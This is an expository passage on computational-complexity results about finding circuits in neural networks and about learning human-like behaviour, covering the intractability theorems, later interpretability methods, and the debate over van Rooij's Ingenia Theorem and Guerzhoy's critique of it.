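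Checking robustness can be manageable too. The user picks a set of neurons and asks whether the output stays the same whenever up to k of them are removed. This is hard in general but fixed-parameter tractable in the size of the chosen set. A set of 10 neurons has only 1,024 subsets to test, however large the rest of the network is. To cover all possible inputs, their algorithm also needs the number of input neurons to be small.

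The table compares these tasks with some others from the paper. In patching, researchers record the neurons' activity on one input and copy some of it into the network while it processes another. Many prefer this to removing neurons, because removal amounts to setting their activity to zero, which is an arbitrary value.

| Task | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | Σp2-complete |
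| Find a few neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a few neurons to patch so that the network gives a chosen output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a few neurons that include a member of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Check robustness to removals from a chosen set | Tractable if the set is small | Tractable if the set and the number of input neurons are small |
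| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Polynomial time | Open |
| Find gnostic neurons | Polynomial time | Open |

### How far the results reach

Like Wareham's results on cognition, these are about worst cases. The network in the clique proof is built to encode a graph, and training might never produce anything like it. Trained networks could have some structure that makes their circuits easy to find.

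Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often give poor results. That evidence is fairly weak, since a better method might easily solve the problems that existing ones handle badly. They recommend studying trained weights to see whether they contain helpful structure. One candidate is redundancy, where many different circuits produce the same behaviour. Redundancy would make a circuit easier to find, but it would leave researchers with several competing explanations and no obvious way to choose between them.

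The theorems are also about one type of network, the multilayer perceptron, studied one neuron at a time. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, contain multilayer perceptrons, so Wareham and his co-authors expect the results to be relevant to neuron-level searches in transformers too. But researchers often treat a whole layer or a larger component as a single unit. This leaves fewer units to search and makes the explanation less detailed.

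Wareham and his co-authors wrote that their hardness results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret neural networks. They recommended looking for other parameters that stay small in practice and designing easier questions whose answers are still useful. They also suggested questions that rely partly on mid-level concepts, which could help connect circuits to algorithms that people can understand.

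This seems a reasonable reading of their own theorems. A safety team that wants to disable a dangerous behaviour may not need the smallest circuit. A larger circuit with one reliable breaking point could be enough. However, a breaking point in the isolated circuit may not be one in the full network, where other neurons can take over.

### Work since 2025

Some researchers have responded by working on a different problem. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, cites the paper for the claim that finding the best circuit is intractable. He proposes "soft circuits", which give every connection a score instead of including or excluding it. The score is the average change in performance from removing that connection alone, so computing it doesn't require searching through combinations of connections.

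Sun tested this on gemma-2-2b, a small language model with more than 79,000 connections between its components, by having it add numbers of up to eight digits. Its soft circuits differed depending on which number was longer, and so did its accuracy, in some cases by more than 20%, although the order of the numbers doesn't change the sum. Soft circuits can therefore reveal something useful about a model, but scoring connections one at a time can miss backups. If either of two connections can do a job alone, removing just one changes nothing, so both get a low score.

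*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) builds directly on quasi-minimal circuits and seeks stronger guarantees. They point out that a circuit can seem minimal when it is not. If two neurons cancel each other out, removing either one changes the output but removing both does not, so an algorithm that tests single neurons will keep them both.

They prove that if adding neurons to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, a simple algorithm that removes one component at a time ends with a circuit from which no component or group of components can be removed. This may still not be the smallest faithful circuit in the network. They also identify certain strict tests of faithfulness that meet the condition.

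Hadad and colleagues use verification software to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the network's throughout a region around each given input. Each region contains infinitely many inputs, but the proof doesn't cover all possible inputs. On a network that recognizes handwritten digits, all the circuits found by the new method passed this test, compared with 19% of those found by an ordinary sampling method. The new method's circuits were larger, averaging about 16 neurons instead of 13, and each took about ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second. Verification software also cannot yet handle the largest models.

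To look for the smallest circuits, they used solvers for an NP-complete problem, much as Adolfi and colleagues had suggested. The solvers give a lower limit on the circuit's size, and in some runs the simple algorithm's circuit matched that limit. These results are consistent with the theorems, which allow for small or favourable cases that an algorithm can solve.

Anani and colleagues address a different weakness of discovery methods, which can find a different circuit when a few examples change. They run the method on many random subsets of the examples and keep only the components it finds consistently. They can then guarantee, with high confidence, that the resulting circuit stays the same after a limited number of changes to the examples. In their tests, such circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and had up to 80% fewer components. This guarantee of stability does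 not show that the circuit is the smallest possible.

Neel Nanda's team has meanwhile changed its whole approach to interpretability. His talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a more pragmatic approach, built around tasks that stand in for important AI safety problems and that researchers can test on today's models.

This change is consistent with the theorems but does not test them, because a team might prefer practical tasks for many reasons, even if small circuits were easy to find.

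## Does his work show that human-level AI cannot be reached by learning?

Wareham has not argued that it does. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest, Patricia Rich, Federico Adolfi, Antonina Kolokolova and Ronald de Haan claimed to prove that learning from data cannot feasibly produce human-like or human-level cognition. Wareham has written papers with four of them, and Kolokolova works in his department at Memorial. The six cite seven works that he co-wrote, including the 2019 textbook and the papers on analogy, segmentation and Bayesian models, but they took the key result behind their proof from someone else. Van Rooij and Guest wrote about the subject again in a 2026 article, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, which Radboud University lists under only their names.

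Wareham's papers are the only evidence of his views on AI, and two of them bear on this question. One is about machines that learn from examples, and the other is about scientists who try to infer how a mind works from its behaviour.

### Learning from demonstration

A robot can learn a task by watching someone do it and working out a policy, which is a set of rules for choosing actions. Wareham (2022) analysed a simple version of this problem in *Exploring Viable Algorithmic Options for Learning from Demonstration (LfD)*. Each demonstration pairs situations with actions the robot should take or avoid. A situation is a set of features, such as "raining" and "cold", and a typical rule is "if it is raining, wear a raincoat". The robot has to find a policy that agrees with every demonstration and stays within set limits on the number of rules and the number of features each rule can mention.

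Wareham proved that this is NP-hard by a reduction from the dominating set problem, which is to find k vertices of a graph such that every other vertex is joined to at least one of them. The reduction creates a feature and a demonstration for each vertex. Each demonstration contains the features of its vertex and that vertex's neighbours. All the demonstrations are of the same action, and a rule can use only one feature, so the rule for a vertex covers the demonstrations for that vertex and its neighbours. Therefore, k rules can cover every demonstration if and only if k vertices can dominate the graph.

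With only one action to learn, a policy with a rule for every feature would be trivial to find, but finding a short one is hard. The problem is W[2]-hard when the number of rules is the parameter, even with one action and one feature per rule. It is also NP-hard when no situation has more than four features. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a policy within a fixed multiple of the smallest possible size. Updating an existing policy after a new demonstration is also hard, whether or not the robot still has the old demonstrations.

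The problem becomes fixed-parameter tractable when the numbers of features and actions are both parameters. For a robot that has all its demonstrations available, the problem is also tractable when there are few actions and few demonstrations, and each demonstration is short with few features per situation. For example, five demonstrations of four situations each, with three features per situation, can contain at most 60 features.

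These algorithms are not yet practical because they try every possible policy. Five features and two actions allow 62 rules, which can be combined in about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ ways. Wareham pointed out that researchers often find much faster algorithms once they know a problem is fixed-parameter tractable. His intractability map for the basic problem has 127 entries, and he filled in 70 of them from six results.

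The introduction to the paper is more relevant to the debate about human-level AI than its theorems are. In it, Wareham described an apparent paradox: many machine learning tasks are NP-hard, yet heuristics solve them "amazingly well in practice". He attributed this to restrictions in real data sets that make them easier than the worst case. He was writing about machine learning tasks in general and did not mention human-level AI. But if he is right, a hardness theorem limits a real system only if the system's data lack such restrictions.

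### Inferring a theory from behaviour

Wareham also co-wrote *How hard is cognitive science?* (Rich, de Haan and colleagues, 2021), which is about an imaginary scientist called Dr. Conjectura. She has an error-free table of situations and how a person behaved in each. She must find an explanation that is consistent with the whole table and short enough to publish. For example, she might assume that people give every option a subjective value and choose any option whose value is high enough. She would then have to find values and a threshold that fit all the recorded choices.

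If there is no limit on length, the problem is uncomputable for some of the languages she might use to write her theories, meaning that no algorithm can ever solve it. With a limit, an algorithm can solve it because there are only finitely many descriptions to consider. For some languages, however, no polynomial-time algorithm can, even if every function the language describes is easy to compute. Checking a proposed explanation takes only polynomial time. These results apply both to theories of what a mind computes and to theories of how it does so.

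Rich and colleagues concluded that no fixed, general procedure can generate good explanations, and that better data would not change this. The theorems support this conclusion if "general" means able to handle any language and any data, but they do not rule out an efficient procedure for one particular kind of theory.

The 2024 paper has a very similar set-up, with an engineer called Dr. Ingenia in place of Dr. Conjectura. Both characters have perfect records of situations and behaviours, a language for describing algorithms and a limit on the description's length. But Conjectura only has to account for the data she already has, while Ingenia needs an algorithm that does well in new situations. The 2024 proof relies on a 2022 result by the theorist Shuichi Hirahara about learning programs, not on the 2021 theorems. Van Rooij and colleagues cite the 2021 paper only to support side arguments,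 such as the claim that engineers could not avoid the difficulty by modelling one mental ability at a time.

### The Ingenia Theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues published their argument in the peer-reviewed journal *Computational Brain & Behavior*. They assume for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, so some algorithm behaves like a human. They ask how hard it would be to find such an algorithm by learning.

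Dr. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which represents how likely people are to meet various situations and how they might behave in them. A situation s is a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that humans might display in situation s. In the problem called AI-by-Learning, Ingenia has to find a program of limited length for an algorithm A that satisfies

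Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that A behaves as a human might in a situation drawn at random. On the right, |Bₛ|/|B| is the probability of doing so by choosing a behaviour at random. If humans might show 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours, random choice succeeds 1% of the time. The algorithm must do better than this by a margin ε(n), which can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The probability that Ingenia's method succeeds can also be similarly small, but not negligible.

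The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a source of examples, each a string of n bits with a yes-or-no label. Either some efficient program of limited length predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to determine which is true.

These two cases are very different, but Hirahara's result implies that no efficient method can always tell them apart. Encryption gives some idea of why. The output of a good cipher looks random to anyone without the key, although a short program containing the key can predict it perfectly.

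Suppose that Ingenia had an efficient method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance by treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. If a perfect program exists, her method must sometimes find a program that beats a coin toss. It cannot find one if no such program exists. Suppose it succeeds in one run out of 100, with a program that is right 51% of the time. After 500 runs she would have a more than 99% chance of at least one success, and with a million fresh examples she could reliably distinguish 51% from 50%. She could therefore tell the two cases apart efficiently, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So there is no efficient method for AI-by-Learning, a result that van Rooij and colleagues call the Ingenia Theorem. Like the other hardness results, it depends on standard conjectures.

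Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that existing AI systems, however impressive they seem, must behave unlike humans in exponentially many situations. Their reason is that developers create these systems either with efficient procedures or by stopping a slow procedure early, and neither can solve AI-by-Learning. They call such systems "decoys" and warn cognitive scientists not to use them as models of the mind. They extend the argument to separate abilities such as language and reasoning, because each also has to cope with an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that nobody can call human-level AI inevitable without an efficient procedure that provably finds it.

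### Is human behaviour one of the hard cases?

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks the argument goes wrong when it applies the theorem to people. He points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the informal description uses D for the distribution of human behaviour, while the proof allows D to be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently.

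If Ingenia's method has to work for every such distribution, the proof is valid, but it is about learning arbitrary functions from examples. Theorists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are infeasible to learn. If the method only has to work for human behaviour, the proof fails, because nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles the distributions that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard. Human behaviour has a lot of structure; a chess player's moves, for example, follow the rules of chess.

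Guerzhoy shows the flaw by applying the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If D stood for these photographs and their labels instead of situations and behaviours, every step of the proof would stay the same. The proof would then seem to show that computers cannot feasibly learn to classify the photographs, which neural networks have been doing since 2012. By the same reasoning, it would also be infeasible to learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

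The theorem is stronger than most worst-case results in one respect, because Ingenia's algorithm can fail in most situations and still count as a success, so the hardness doesn't come from a few unusually difficult situations. But the theorem is still about the worst case among distributions, and human behaviour is one particular distribution. Guerzhoy compares the mistake of applying the theorem to human behaviour with calling one logical formula hard to satisfy because the general satisfiability problem is NP-complete.

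Guerzhoy also considers a possible defence based on a point van Rooij has stressed, that the theorem covers only distributions a computer can sample efficiently. This excludes some of the strangest distributions, but he answers that it leaves many that are nothing like human behaviour, including some in which people would often produce gibberish. For the same reason, he rejects the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data and a low standard of success make Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but having to handle arbitrary distributions may make it harder.

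The paper's definition of human-like behaviour gives another reason to think people may not be a hard case. An algorithm succeeds in a situation if it does something a human might do. If the situations are questions, a human might answer "I don't know" to almost any of them, so a program that always gave this answer would easily beat chance, although nobody would call it human-like. The restrictions on Ingenia's programming language don't exclude such a program. A stricter definition would exclude it, and the general problem would still be intractable. But the example shows that a problem can be intractable for arbitrary distributions and still have a trivial solution for the one that matters.

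### Can the proof be repaired?

One possible repair is to find a part of human behaviour that nobody could learn from examples. With pen and paper, people can carry out many algorithms, including encryption methods designed to produce unpredictable results. Guerzhoy doubts that this is enough. Learning may become much easier if the data include the steps that people write down. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, failure to learn is unsurprising and is little evidence about human-level AI. Many of the algorithms that people use also exist as computer code, which could be in the training data. A successful repair would need an example that is both unlearnable and important to human-level intelligence.

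It would also have to deal with inductive biases, the tendencies of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for instance, learn well from photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images. The existing proof covers every learning method whatever its biases, so Guerzhoy does not consider this a flaw in it. But a method that fails on arbitrary distributions might have biases that suit human behaviour. Nobody has proved whether such a method exists. A proof that none does would need a mathematical description of how people behave, which cognitive scientists don't have.

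*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) takes a similar view of a wider range of arguments. According to the paper, even the sceptical arguments that can be stated formally are far from proof, usually because the cognitive science is not developed enough or because worst-case results do not settle average cases. The paper is on Guerzhoy's own website, so it is not independent support for his criticism.

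The objection about distributions seems decisive. The Ingenia Theorem holds for arbitrary distributions, but this does not imply that learning cannot produce human-level AI or that existing systems are decoys. A procedure that cannot solve a problem in general may still solve the instances people care about, as programs for NP-hard problems often do.

Two of the paper's other points don't depend on the theorem. The first is that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable. Guerzhoy agrees, though few engineering forecasts are proved mathematically. The second is that two systems can behave alike but work differently, and van Rooij and colleagues are right about this. For example, two programs can sort a list correctly by different methods, so the sorted list doesn't reveal which method was used. A language model could therefore match human behaviour closely and still be a poor theory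 of how people think.

### What can current systems tell us?

In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Van Rooij and colleagues had written in September 2024 that the performance of AI systems "cannot scale up", and that engineers cannot feasibly reproduce abilities such as reasoning and problem-solving. The proof is strong evidence against any reading of their theorem that puts a low limit on what learned systems can do in mathematics.

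It does not contradict the theorem, which is about behaving as humans might. No human had proved the hypothesis in more than 160 years, so a correct proof might even count as un-human-like behaviour. One achievement in mathematics is also little evidence of how a system would handle the whole range of situations that people deal with. AI-by-Learning covers only learning from samples of human behaviour, while a mathematical system can also learn from a program that checks its proofs.

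This makes the theorem less relevant to most debates about advanced AI, which are about what the systems can do. Van Rooij and colleagues treat "human-like" and "human-level" together, but a system could outperform people at most work without behaving much like them.

A more direct test would compare people with AI systems in many unfamiliar situations. Van Rooij and colleagues cite studies from 2023, including work on speech recognition and language, in which apparent similarities disappeared under stricter testing. These studies are evidence about the systems of the time, but later systems need new tests. Van Rooij and colleagues also say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. This makes it hard to know what would change their minds, since they could always blame a result that favoured AI on weak testing.

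Their claim that existing systems fail even the theorem's low standard is doubtful, at least for written conversation. A random string of 100 characters is almost never something a person would say, so a chatbot that gave a plausible human reply only one time in ten would be far above chance. Current chatbots do much better than that. But the theorem concerns what happens as situations grow longer without limit, so no finite set of conversations could settle whether a system meets its standard.
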